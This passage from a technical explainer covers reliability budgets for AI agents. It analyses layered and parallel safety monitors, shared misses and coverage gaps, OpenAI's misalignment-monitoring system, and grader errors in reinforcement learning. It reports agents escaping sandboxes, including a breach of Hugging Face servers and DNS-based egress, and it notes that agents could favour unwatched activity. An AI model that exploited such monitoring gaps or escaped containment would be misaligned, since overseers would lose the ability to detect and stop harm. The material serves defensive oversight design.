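Mistakes in $k$ matter less. A team that believed the second part's cost was 2 when it was really 4 would pay 308, 3% more than the minimum. Choices between whole models are less stable. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) assigned models to types of work within a spending limit and measured the margin, which is how much uncertainty in the evaluator's scores the best assignment could tolerate before another became better. At one spending limit, the median margin was 0.0026, and the margins were small compared with evaluators' measured errors. The test shows only when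 the best choice changes, though, and the loss from a slightly wrong choice may be small.

The same reasoning applies when a team divides resources instead of errors. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) works out how to divide 12,000 output tokens among five agents working in sequence. The best division gives more tokens to the agents that improve slowly. In a numerical example, it beats an equal division and two simple proportional ones.

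In Sun and colleagues' cascade, the cost-based rule gives cheaper models more of the error budget, because each question they answer saves a call to a more expensive model. Compared with an equal division, this rule raised accuracy per unit of cost by 11% to 47% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3 points. Calling a division the cheapest therefore requires stating the result it must achieve.

Reliability engineers have long faced the same problem with hardware, which they call *apportionment*. The ARINC method, named after Aeronautical Radio, Inc., divides the permitted failure rate in proportion to the parts' current failure rates. If two parts fail at 2% and 4% and the budget is 3%, their limits are 1% and 2%. The AGREE method, named after a US advisory group on electronic equipment, accounts for each part's complexity, its operating time and the chance that its failure brings down the system.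 ARINC's rule is easy to apply to AI components, but it gives the largest allowance to whichever part currently fails most often, even if that part would be the easiest to improve.

### Budgets for long tasks

The error budget for a long task is divided among its steps in the same way as among components. If an agent is allowed to fail on 1% of tasks and each task takes 1,000 steps, each step can fail only about 0.001% of the time, assuming errors are independent. Under the same assumption, a model that gets 99.9% of steps right would fail on about 63% of these tasks.

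Checking each step and retrying after a rejection can make the demand on the model much easier to meet. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a process that keeps the first result to pass a check and gives up if $t$ attempts in a row fail it. If each attempt is rejected with probability $q$ and a share $\alpha$ of accepted results are wrong, the probability of getting through $N$ steps without an error is at least

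$$\left[(1-q^t)(1-\alpha)\right]^N$$

More attempts reduce $q^t$, the chance of running out of attempts, but not $\alpha$, because a wrong result that passes the check ends the retries. For the process to fail on at most a share $\delta$ of tasks, $\alpha$ must therefore be below $1-(1-\delta)^{1/N}$. For the 1,000-step task, that is again about 0.001%, but the limit now applies to accepted results instead of everything the model produces.

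If the model gets a share $g$ of its attempts wrong, and the checker has recall $\rho$ and false-positive rate $\phi$, then

$$\alpha = \frac{g(1-\rho)}{g(1-\rho)+(1-g)(1-\phi)}$$

If a model is wrong on 0.1% of attempts, and its checker catches 99.2% of errors but also rejects 5% of correct results, about 1.5% of tasks fail with at most four attempts per step. Allowing five attempts lowers this to 0.87%, which is within the budget. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to 0.84%, because the remaining failures come from errors the checker accepts. If the model were wrong on 1% of attempts, about 8% of tasks would fail even with unlimited attempts, and the checker would need to catch 99.91% of errors to bring the failure rate below 1%.

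Tasks with retries often use fewer attempts than their limit allows. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a 100-step task with up to 12 attempts per step uses fewer than 200 attempts on average, out of a possible 1,200. But a stricter checker may be more expensive to run or may reject more correct results, and both make the task more expensive.

The calculation assumes that attempts at the same step are independent and equally likely to succeed. If a checker always rejects a certain correct result, retrying won't help. The model must also be able to get the step right. In Liu and colleagues' arithmetic tests, a small DeepSeek model solved 8% of one set of addition problems on the first attempt and 98% at least once in 32 attempts. Also in 32 attempts, it solved none of the multiplication problems in base 7 (counting in sevens instead of tens) with numbers of seven or more digits. Those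 tests checked answers against known solutions, and none of the paper's experiments tests the guarantee for long chains.

A system can also vote on each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, language models had gone wrong after at most a few hundred steps. The paper's system, MAKER, completed more than a million without an error, using relatively small models without extended reasoning.

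MAKER gives each move to a separate model call, which sees only what it needs for that move. It keeps asking for answers until one leads every other by $k$ votes. It also throws away answers with warning signs such as bad formatting, because a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too. If one answer is right with probability $p$, and all wrong answers are the same, the vote picks the right one with probability

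$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

The lead needed to keep the whole task within a 1% failure budget grows slowly with its length:

| Error rate of a single answer | Lead needed for 1,000 steps | Lead needed for 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 votes | 5 votes |
| 10% | 6 votes | 9 votes |

One perfect run is weak evidence of reliability, because it would not be surprising even from a system that succeeded only one time in ten. The case for higher reliability comes from the formula, which holds only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. If a model usually makes the same mistake at some step, voting makes that mistake more certain. The Towers of Hanoi also has small, predefined steps with exact answers that are easy to compare, while an agent working on a company's software often has neither such steps nor such answers.

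*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) makes a similar claim for simple majority voting: five agents that are each wrong 5% of the time are together wrong only 0.11% of the time, if their errors are independent. Even that error rate would use up a 1% budget in nine steps. If all five agents made the same mistake on one step in 1,000, extra votes would not reduce the error rate below 0.1% per step.

### Are additive budgets too strict?

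Systems with additive budgets can look needlessly cautious. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the measured contributions in Sun and colleagues' cascade totalled 18.2%, well below the overall budget of 25%. The procedure still rejected the cascade because the third stage contributed 3.12%, above its limit of 3.07%. The cascade would have passed with one fewer wrong answer among that stage's 384 questions.

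*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) describes a group of language models that either acts on an answer or defers. Its budget for wrong actions is made up of three smaller allowances. With a 10% budget, the system deferred every question in all five test sets. With a 30% budget, the rate of wrong actions on four of them was between 0% and 3.9%, so most of the budget went unused.

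Adding the allowances accounts for little of this caution. When failures are rare and roughly independent, the sum is very close to the true total, as in the example of 2.97% and 3%. The GSM8K cascade failed because its budget was divided too rigidly, leaving some of the allowance unused in the first two stages. The team could divide the budget differently but would then have to test the new plan on fresh questions, because the guarantee doesn't cover a budget chosen after seeing the test results. The act-or-defer system relies on cautious estimates of reliability from limited data, so more data might help it more than combining the allowances differently.

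Adding up error rates across steps can be far too strict when errors cluster. If tasks had 1,000 steps and all errors fell in the same 1% of tasks, each step could have a 1% error rate, a thousand times the additive limit, and the system would still meet a 1% target for task failure. Agents may also notice and correct earlier mistakes, and Liu and colleagues point out that their threshold isn't necessary for systems that can do this.

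But a team can't know in advance that its errors will cluster or that its agents will repair them. If each step had an independent 1% chance of error, almost every 1,000-step task would contain at least one. The additive limit is the safe choice until the team has measured failures over whole tasks. The team can then relax the limit for each step as far as those measurements allow.

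## What is gained by combining several monitors?

If an operator can't find one monitor that meets both of the fleet's limits (a recall of at least 0.947 and a false-positive rate of at most 0.73%), they can try combining several weaker ones. The gain depends on how the operator connects the monitors and how many mistakes the monitors share.

### Monitors in sequence

In a sequence, each monitor reads only what the one before it flagged, and an alarm goes out only if every monitor flags the task. Any layer can therefore lose a harmful task for good. The recalls multiply, so layers with recalls of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99 together reach

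$$0.98 \times 0.97 \times 0.99 = 0.941$$

Each layer alone would meet the fleet's recall requirement, but the layers in sequence would not, and the fleet would have about 5.3 incidents a year. To meet the requirement, three layers with equal recall would each need a recall of about 0.982.

In return, the false-positive rates multiply too. Each of the three layers could wrongly flag 19% of the harmless tasks it reads, and the combined false-positive rate would still stay within 0.73%. A single monitor with a 19% rate would send the reviewers about 520 false alarms a day.

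These rates have to hold for the tasks that each layer reads. The first layer flags a harmless task and sends it on only if it resembles a harmful one, so the second layer will probably flag it more often than it flags ordinary harmless tasks. The same effect helps slightly on harmful tasks, because the first layer tends to flag the blatant ones, which later layers are also more likely to flag. If the three recalls above were measured on all harmful tasks, the recall of the sequence must lie between 0.94, when no two layers miss the same task, and 0.97, when the misses overlap completely.

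Anthropic's two-stage classifier for coding agents is a real example of monitors run in sequence. Going by its published rates, the second stage clears about 95% of the harmless actions and about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage would have blocked. That looks like a good tradeoff for a coding tool, but the classifier wouldn't work for the fleet, because the first stage's recall of 0.934 would already be too low and no later stage could make up for it.

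### Monitors side by side

If any one of several monitors can raise the alarm, a harmful task gets through only when all of them miss it. If their misses are independent, the miss rates multiply, so two monitors with a recall of 0.80 each reach a combined recall of $1 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.96$. Their false alarms add up, minus any overlap, so each of the two monitors can use only about half of the fleet's false-alarm limit.

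Neither arrangement would make the two StepShield judges from the earlier comparison good enough. The first had 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate, and the second had 88% recall and a 0.9% false-positive rate. In sequence, their combined recall can't exceed the second judge's 88%, and it would be about 84% if their errors were independent. Side by side, they would raise at least as many false alarms as the first judge alone, whose false-positive rate is nearly eight times the limit.

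With three monitors, the operator can also require two of them to agree. Suppose each has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, which is far from good enough for a monitor used alone. The table shows their combined performance, first when their errors are independent and then when all three share a fifth of their misses and a fifth of their false positives.

| Alarm goes out when | Recall, independent | False-positive rate, independent | Recall, a fifth shared | False-positive rate, a fifth shared |
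|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three flag the task | 0.73 | 0.01% | 0.76 | 1.0% |
| At least two flag it | 0.97 | 0.73% | 0.96 | 1.5% |
| Any one flags it | 0.999 | 14.3% | 0.98 | 12.5% |

If the monitors' errors are independent, combining three inadequate monitors with the two-out-of-three rule just meets both of the fleet's limits. If a fifth of the errors are shared, recall is still fine, but the reviewers get twice as many alarms as they can handle. Shared false alarms cause the problem in this example, although people who worry about shared errors usually think of misses. A harmless task that looks bad to every monitor triggers an alarm under any voting rule.

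### How shared misses limit recall

Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for common-cause failures, called the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a share $\beta$ of each component's failures hits all the duplicates at once, and that the rest are independent. For $n$ monitors side by side, each with miss rate $q$, the combined miss rate is approximately

$$\beta q + \left[(1-\beta)q\right]^n$$

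Take the two monitors with a recall of 0.80 again and suppose that a fifth of each one's misses are shared. The shared misses come to $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ and the independent misses that coincide come to $0.16^2 = 0.026$, so the pair's recall is 0.934 instead of 0.96. At that recall the fleet has 5.6 incidents a year and fails to meet the target, which it would have met at 0.96. A third such monitor would raise recall to 0.956, which is enough. But adding more monitors can't raise recall above 0.96, because they would all miss the shared 4%.

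For the fleet, two such monitors are enough only if $\beta$ is below about 0.10. Above about 0.26, no number of them is enough.

Why would monitors built by different people share misses at all? Eckhardt and Lee (1985) answered the same question about independently written versions of a program, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Applied to monitors, let $\theta$ be the probability that a monitor misses a given harmful task, where the monitor is drawn at random from all those that a team might have built. The miss rate of one monitor is the average of $\theta$ over all harmful tasks. Two monitors both miss a task with probability $\theta^2$, and the average of that is

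$$\operatorname{E}[\theta^2] = \left(\operatorname{E}[\theta]\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The probability that two independently built monitors both miss a task is the product of their miss rates plus the variance in the probability of a miss across tasks. That variance is zero only if every task is equally hard, so even monitors built by teams that never spoke to each other will miss the same tasks more often than chance.

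The beta-factor model is too simple in that it puts a ceiling of 0.96 on recall, however many monitors are added. Suppose one harmful task in ten is hard, and each monitor independently misses 65% of the hard tasks and 15% of the others. Each monitor then has a recall of 0.80, and two together reach 0.9375, almost the same as in the beta-factor example. But three reach 0.97 and four reach 0.98. The ceiling exists only if there are some harmful tasks that no monitor available to the operator would catch. This is hard to know in advance, so it seems prudent to plan with the ceiling until a test shows that the third monitor catches what the other two miss.

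The formula assumes that the teams choose their designs without regard to each other. A team that builds a second monitor specifically for the first one's blind spots can do better than the formula predicts, and even better than if the two monitors' misses were independent. Suppose the first monitor misses 20 of 100 harmful tasks. A second monitor with a recall of 0.90 whose ten misses all fall among those 20 gives the pair a recall of 0.90. A second monitor with a recall of only 0.60 that catches 16 of the 20 gives the pair a recall of 0.96, so choosing the second monitor by its overall recall would produce the worse pair.

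To estimate $\beta$, a team has to run both monitors on the same harmful tasks and count the ones that both miss. This takes a lot of data. On 200 harmful tasks, two monitors with a recall of 0.80 would both miss about eight if their misses were independent and about 13 if a fifth of their misses were shared. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

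Most of the available measurements are of language models as answerers and graders, and they are discouraging. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that also holds for monitors, upgrading every monitor would reduce misses but raise $\beta$.

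Rao and Callison-Burch ran their own experiment, mostly in September 2026, with two kinds of judge that seemed likely to be independent because they work very differently. A *decision model* returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text, while an ordinary language-model judge can reason before it answers. The experiment compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each judge graded about 5,000 pairs of a text and a criterion, taken from seven public benchmarks with human judgements.

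The judges tended to make the same errors. When Jev made one of its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The companies' more expensive models also repeated the errors.

A rough translation into the beta-factor model, in which a share $\beta$ of the errors is shared and the rest coincide at the chance rate, gives a $\beta$ of about 0.92 for Jev and 0.74 for the Decider. At those values, a second monitor would raise recall from 0.80 to only 0.82 and 0.85, respectively. These estimates are probably too pessimistic for errors in general, because a confident error is more likely than a hesitant one to come from something misleading in the case itself, which would mislead other judges too.

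Some of the judges' shared "errors" may come from reading the rating instructions in the same way. On seven of the nine sets of texts, the judges had to place most answers on a scale, and they agreed with each other more than with the human raters. On six of those seven, Jev and all the language models gave lower ratings on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that unstated rating conventions could produce this pattern. If so, clearer instructions might remove some of the shared errors. Whether an agent has deleted a customer's data depends less on convention, so the 96% can't be assumed to hold for the fleet.

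The experiment also tested cascades from a decision model to a language model. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the right answers to set the confidence thresholds, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. Such a cascade improves on its second judge only where the first is confident and right and the second would have been wrong, and there were few such cases. The cascades did save money, since the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. That may justify building one, but an operator who wants higher recall needs a different method.

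The obvious monitors to combine are ones that read different evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers typically have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and its reasoning text. All monitors of this type fail together if the text leaves out what matters. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that reading an agent's reasoning will fail to catch harms the agent can cause without complex reasoning, and recommends this method as one layer among several. AISI also reports that, in its own tests, several of the properties that make systems easy to monitor are getting weaker.

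A monitor can read the model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it runs, instead of its text. A small classifier that does this is called a *probe*. A probe may still miss the same failures as a monitor that reads text. An interpretability researcher's post, *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough*, describes probes that predicted the risk of an agent's next tool call with about 90% accuracy. It leaves open whether the probes partly recover evidence that is already in the text, and whether they catch failures that current monitors miss. To answer the second question, an operator would need to know what share of the text monitor's misses the probe catches, which the 90% figure doesn't show.

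### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system that combines both kinds of monitor. It watches the company's own agents during training, testing and internal use. NDTV Profit and a Spanish-language report, Diario TI's *OpenAI*, give the details:

| Layer | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Flag as many possible problems as they can, at the price of false alarms |
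| 1: model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations |
| 2: investigative agent | The agent's whole history | Reconstructs events and can run code in an isolated environment |
| 3: automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript together with network logs and other records | Decides whether to alert a person |
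| People | The evidence gathered so far | Examine the affected systems and contain the incident |

The monitors run mostly in sequence, starting with the probes, which need the least compute. It makes sense to tune the probes for recall, because later layers can remove false alarms but never receive the cases the probes miss.

The one exception is a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag, which goes to the reviewer anyway. This sample is meant to show what the probes miss. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and without a sample of unflagged traffic it would have no routine way to find out. The sample catches very few additional harmful actions. If the probes had a recall of 0.98, it would raise recall to 0.981.

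A team learns more from such a sample when misses are more common. Probes with a recall of 0.98 would miss one of the 50 harmful tasks that reach the fleet's monitor each year. A 5% sample would require about 50,000 extra reviews a year and include a missed task about once in 20 years, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. The sample is more useful to a company with far more traffic or more frequent misbehaviour.

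OpenAI sends its most sensitive traffic straight to the reviewer, bypassing the probes. This traffic includes *frontier reinforcement learning runs*, in which the newest models learn by trial and reward, and all internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. Bypassing them removes their recall from the product of recalls, but it gives the expensive reviewer more work.

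Layer 3 uses network logs, which the agent can't shape simply by writing a misleading transcript. But it receives only the cases that the earlier layers passed on, so it can identify false alarms but can't catch cases those layers missed. The logs can raise recall only if a monitor that reads them can flag a case by itself, in parallel with the monitors that read the transcript.

In August, when OpenAI was introducing the expanded system, it said monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the work covered, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI said it wouldn't charge customers for the extra computing. Having every monitor read everything would presumably require more.

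### Time and attention in a layered system

A sequence of monitors also takes time, because each layer waits for the one before. For frontier training and internal Codex traffic, the reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Where paging is switched on, high-priority security alerts typically reach the responsible staff within 15 minutes. So even if everything works as planned, a person might not hear of an action until about 45 minutes after it happens. That may be soon enough to stop an agent that is slowly working its way into another system, but it is far too slow to stop the fleet's deletions.

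False alarms make the delay worse. Diario TI reports that false alarms keep OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for all work. OpenAI pages staff at any hour only for frontier training. It pages them during working hours for other traffic and has turned paging off for internal Codex use.

Suppose the fleet's reviewers worked 40 hours a week, harmful tasks were spread evenly over all 168 hours, and reviewers always saw alarms from outside working hours too late to stop the task. The chance of a timely interruption would fall from 0.95 to about 0.23, and the fleet would have 39 incidents a year with the same monitor. OpenAI's system can already pause some work automatically after a critical alert, and the company is working on a safeguard that pauses activity if nobody dismisses such an alert within 30 minutes. The safeguard would largely stop timely interruption from depending on office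 hours, but every false critical alert at night would stop some legitimate work.

### The replay and the September detection

OpenAI cites two incidents in support of its system. In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped from the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems.

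OpenAI produced this reconstruction itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. OpenAI also expanded the system after this incident, so the replay is more a check of the repair than a test on an unseen case. An alert also doesn't stop an agent by itself. The July agents were running in an evaluation, and if evaluations fall under the working-hours rule, an alert on a Friday evening could wait until Monday morning, about twice as long as the 30 hours of warning.

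The September case is better evidence because it happened live. During a training run, a model used DNS queries (the lookups that translate internet names into addresses) to reach the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened containment.

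Still, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the detected case was the only one or one of ten, and Diario TI found no detection rates in the company's text. OpenAI does report that monitors built on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more test cases than monitors built on two sibling models, Terra and Luna, but it concedes that part of the advantage comes from instructions it had optimised for Sol.

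### Coverage sets the upper limit

Combining monitors would not have helped when the July incident began, because OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors weren't running in that evaluation, so their recall there was zero. If harm is equally common in watched and unwatched traffic, the share of traffic watched limits the overall recall of a group of monitors just as it does for a single monitor. Adding monitors to the same traffic raises their combined recall on that traffic but doesn't increase coverage.

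Suppose the fleet has one monitor that covers 80% of the tasks with a recall of 0.80. Its overall recall is 0.64, and the fleet has about 20 incidents a year. Adding a second, independent monitor on the same tasks would raise overall recall to 0.77. Extending the first monitor to all tasks would raise it to 0.80, without the work of building a second monitor or the risk that both monitors miss the same harmful tasks. The two monitors together have a recall of 0.96 on the tasks they cover, which meets the fleet's requirement only if they cover at least 98.7% of the harmful tasks.

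The assumption that unwatched activity is no worse than the rest is also doubtful. Teams may leave monitors off in test environments because they think those environments are safe, but in July the agents' task in the test environment was to attack software. An agent that knows which activity goes unwatched could also prefer that activity.

OpenAI has since greatly widened its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that it now monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with internal Codex use. According to Diario TI, the monitoring covers every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-use environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and most workloads for somewhat weaker models. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *External evaluators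 find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, reported that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several vulnerabilities in the version in place until 21 July.

Coverage of customers' use is narrower. A version of the system monitors tool use by models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity risk. It covers tool-using requests made through OpenAI's Responses API but not those made through its Chat Completions API. OpenAI's promises not to retain some customers' data can also limit how much context the monitors have. Flagged cases don't routinely go to OpenAI's reviewers. The system can pause the conversation where the software supports it, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, so the chance of a timely interruption depends partly on the customer.

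A developer's statement that it monitors its agents therefore involves two claims, which *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) separates in a proposal for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The first is that monitors run in every internal setting where the company uses its models, and the second is that the monitors would detect a rogue agent if there were one. The July replay is relevant only to the second claim. To test the first, an evaluator needs a list of everything the agents run on, from a source other than the monitoring system's own logs, because those logs don't record environments that have no monitor.

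## How accurate must a grader be when a model is trained on its verdicts?

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several answers to each of many problems. A grader, often called a verifier, gives accepted answers a reward of 1 and rejected answers a reward of 0. The grader may be a program that compares answers with a key, a set of tests that run the model's code, or another language model. Training makes accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, and then the model writes new answers.

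When a model is trained on a grader's verdicts, the grader's mistakes change what it has to grade next, while a monitor's misses normally don't affect which tasks follow. The formal definitions in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) allow for this by making the probability that the model produces an accepted wrong answer depend on the model's parameters, so it changes during training even if the grader stays the same.

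In the literature on training, a false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, while in monitoring it is a harmless case that the monitor flags. The terms *false acceptance* and *false rejection* avoid this ambiguity.

### The condition for learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether grading errors only slow training down or can also change where it ends up. Their theory assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. If the grader accepts a share $\delta_a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\delta_r$ of correct ones, the outcome depends on

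$$J = 1 - \delta_a - \delta_r$$

This is Youden's index again.

The theory covers GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method that compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training pushes its probability up or down. On average, correct answers earn $J$ more reward than wrong ones, so their advantage is higher by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest case, the probability $p$ that the model answers a problem wrongly changes at the rate

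$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly $J$, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. The formula also shows that a model can't learn a problem it never gets right ($p = 1$), because there is no correct answer to reinforce.

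Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem, four correct and four wrong. A grader that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones has a $J$ of 0.7. On average, it accepts 3.6 of the correct answers and 0.8 of the wrong ones, and training improves the model at about 70% of the speed it would with a perfect grader. A second grader accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects half of the correct ones, so its $J$ is −0.1. On average, it accepts 2 of the correct answers and 2.4 of the wrong ones, and training makes the model worse.

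A grader with a negative $J$ can still look accurate. If a model solves only 5% of a hard set of problems, a grader that accepts 5% of the wrong answers and 3% of the correct ones is right about 90% of the time, but has a $J$ of −0.02.

When $J$ is positive, the theory says that noise changes the speed of learning but not the final accuracy. At a $J$ of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the correct rewards at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems at the first attempt. The results after training are averages of five runs:

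| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change at zero is as sharp as the theory predicts. The claim about final accuracy is less certain, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. That claim also holds only if training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many developers add such a penalty, and Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at an error rate that depends on $J$, so a noisier grader permanently lowers accuracy.

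The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 suggest that false acceptances do more damage than false rejections. Rad and colleagues cite their convergence rates as support, but those rates suggest the opposite, because errors disappear faster late in training when there are no false rejections. A better explanation is the start of training, when about 87% of answers are wrong. If a grader accepts 70% of those wrong answers, most of the answers it accepts are wrong. A grader that accepts only correct answers pushes the model more strongly toward correct answers, even if it misses most of them.

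### How much random noise can training tolerate?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. Training with correct test results raised the score on 90 validation problems from 0.487 to 0.890. In other runs, they flipped all the test results for a randomly chosen share of the groups of answers. At flip rates of up to 20%, the score stayed within 1 point of the result without flipping. It was 1.4 points lower at 25%, 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%.

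These are averages of three to six runs, and the uncertainty is larger than the losses. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so Plesner and colleagues say they haven't established a general tolerance threshold.

The result also depends on how the noise is added. Flipping all the verdicts in a group reverses the advantage of every answer in it. At a 20% flip rate, four groups in five push the model the right way and one pushes it equally hard the wrong way, so the average push is 60% as strong as it would be without noise. Flipping individual verdicts instead scrambles the comparisons within a group. At a 10% flip rate, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with group flips, compared with 0.900 without noise. The individual-flip figure comes from only two runs.

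Tolerance for wrong rewards also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although $J$ is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

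Errors in the answer key harm training more than randomly flipped verdicts do. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training on wrong annotations gave results 8–10% worse than training on clean data. Earlier studies had reported that models could learn almost as well from entirely wrong annotations, but the supposedly wrong data contained correct answers, which Zhu and Kang removed. When models were trained to turn questions into database queries, real human annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

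### Estimating and correcting the error rates

A team that knows its grader's error rates can adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do this. The *backward correction* replaces each observed reward $\tilde{R}$ with

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R}-\delta_a}{1-\delta_a-\delta_r}$$

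If the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the corrected reward is about 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. Averaged over the grader's errors, correct answers then get exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. But the correction divides by $J$, so as $J$ approaches zero, the corrected rewards become very large and training becomes unstable.

The *forward correction* needs only the false-rejection rate. It gives accepted answers a weight of $\delta_r$ and rejected answers a weight of $\delta_r - 1$, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the same example. The average weight is then zero for correct answers and $-J$ for wrong ones, so the expected update points in the same direction as with a perfect grader. Both corrections have to come after GRPO compares answers within the group, because that comparison would otherwise cancel them.

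To estimate the false-rejection rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. If the second model checks 60 of the rejected answers and finds ten of them correct, about 100 of the 600 are probably correct. If all 400 accepted answers are also correct, the false-rejection rate is about 100 / 500, or 20%.

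Across six maths benchmarks, the forward correction with this estimate raised the average accuracy of four models by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. All four models did worse with a language model as the grader than with the checker. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% with the language model grader.

The estimate assumes that every answer the checker accepts is correct, so it can't be used to detect false acceptances. Cai and colleagues tested noise that depended on the answer's format. The false acceptance rate was 20% for every format, while the false rejection rate was 5% for some formats ($J$ = 0.75) and 45% for others ($J$ = 0.35). Uncorrected training still lowered accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, whereas training with the corrections raised it to between 31% and 32%. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against false acceptances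 that a model can learn to trigger.

### What mistakes do real graders make?

Rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, often because of formatting or notation. In studies that Gupta and Joshi collect, such checkers recognise only 86–93% of correct maths answers on average, and 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions. Unit tests err in the other direction, because incorrect code can pass a few tests. For 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, an automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests.

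Language models used as graders also tend to accept too much, and some accept answers that contain no solution at all. When an answer consisted of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. The tendency isn't universal, though. The table includes a reward model that rejects far more than it should:

| Grader | Wrong cases accepted | Correct cases rejected | $J$ |
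|---|---|---|---|
| Weak language-model judge, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak language-model judge, science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |
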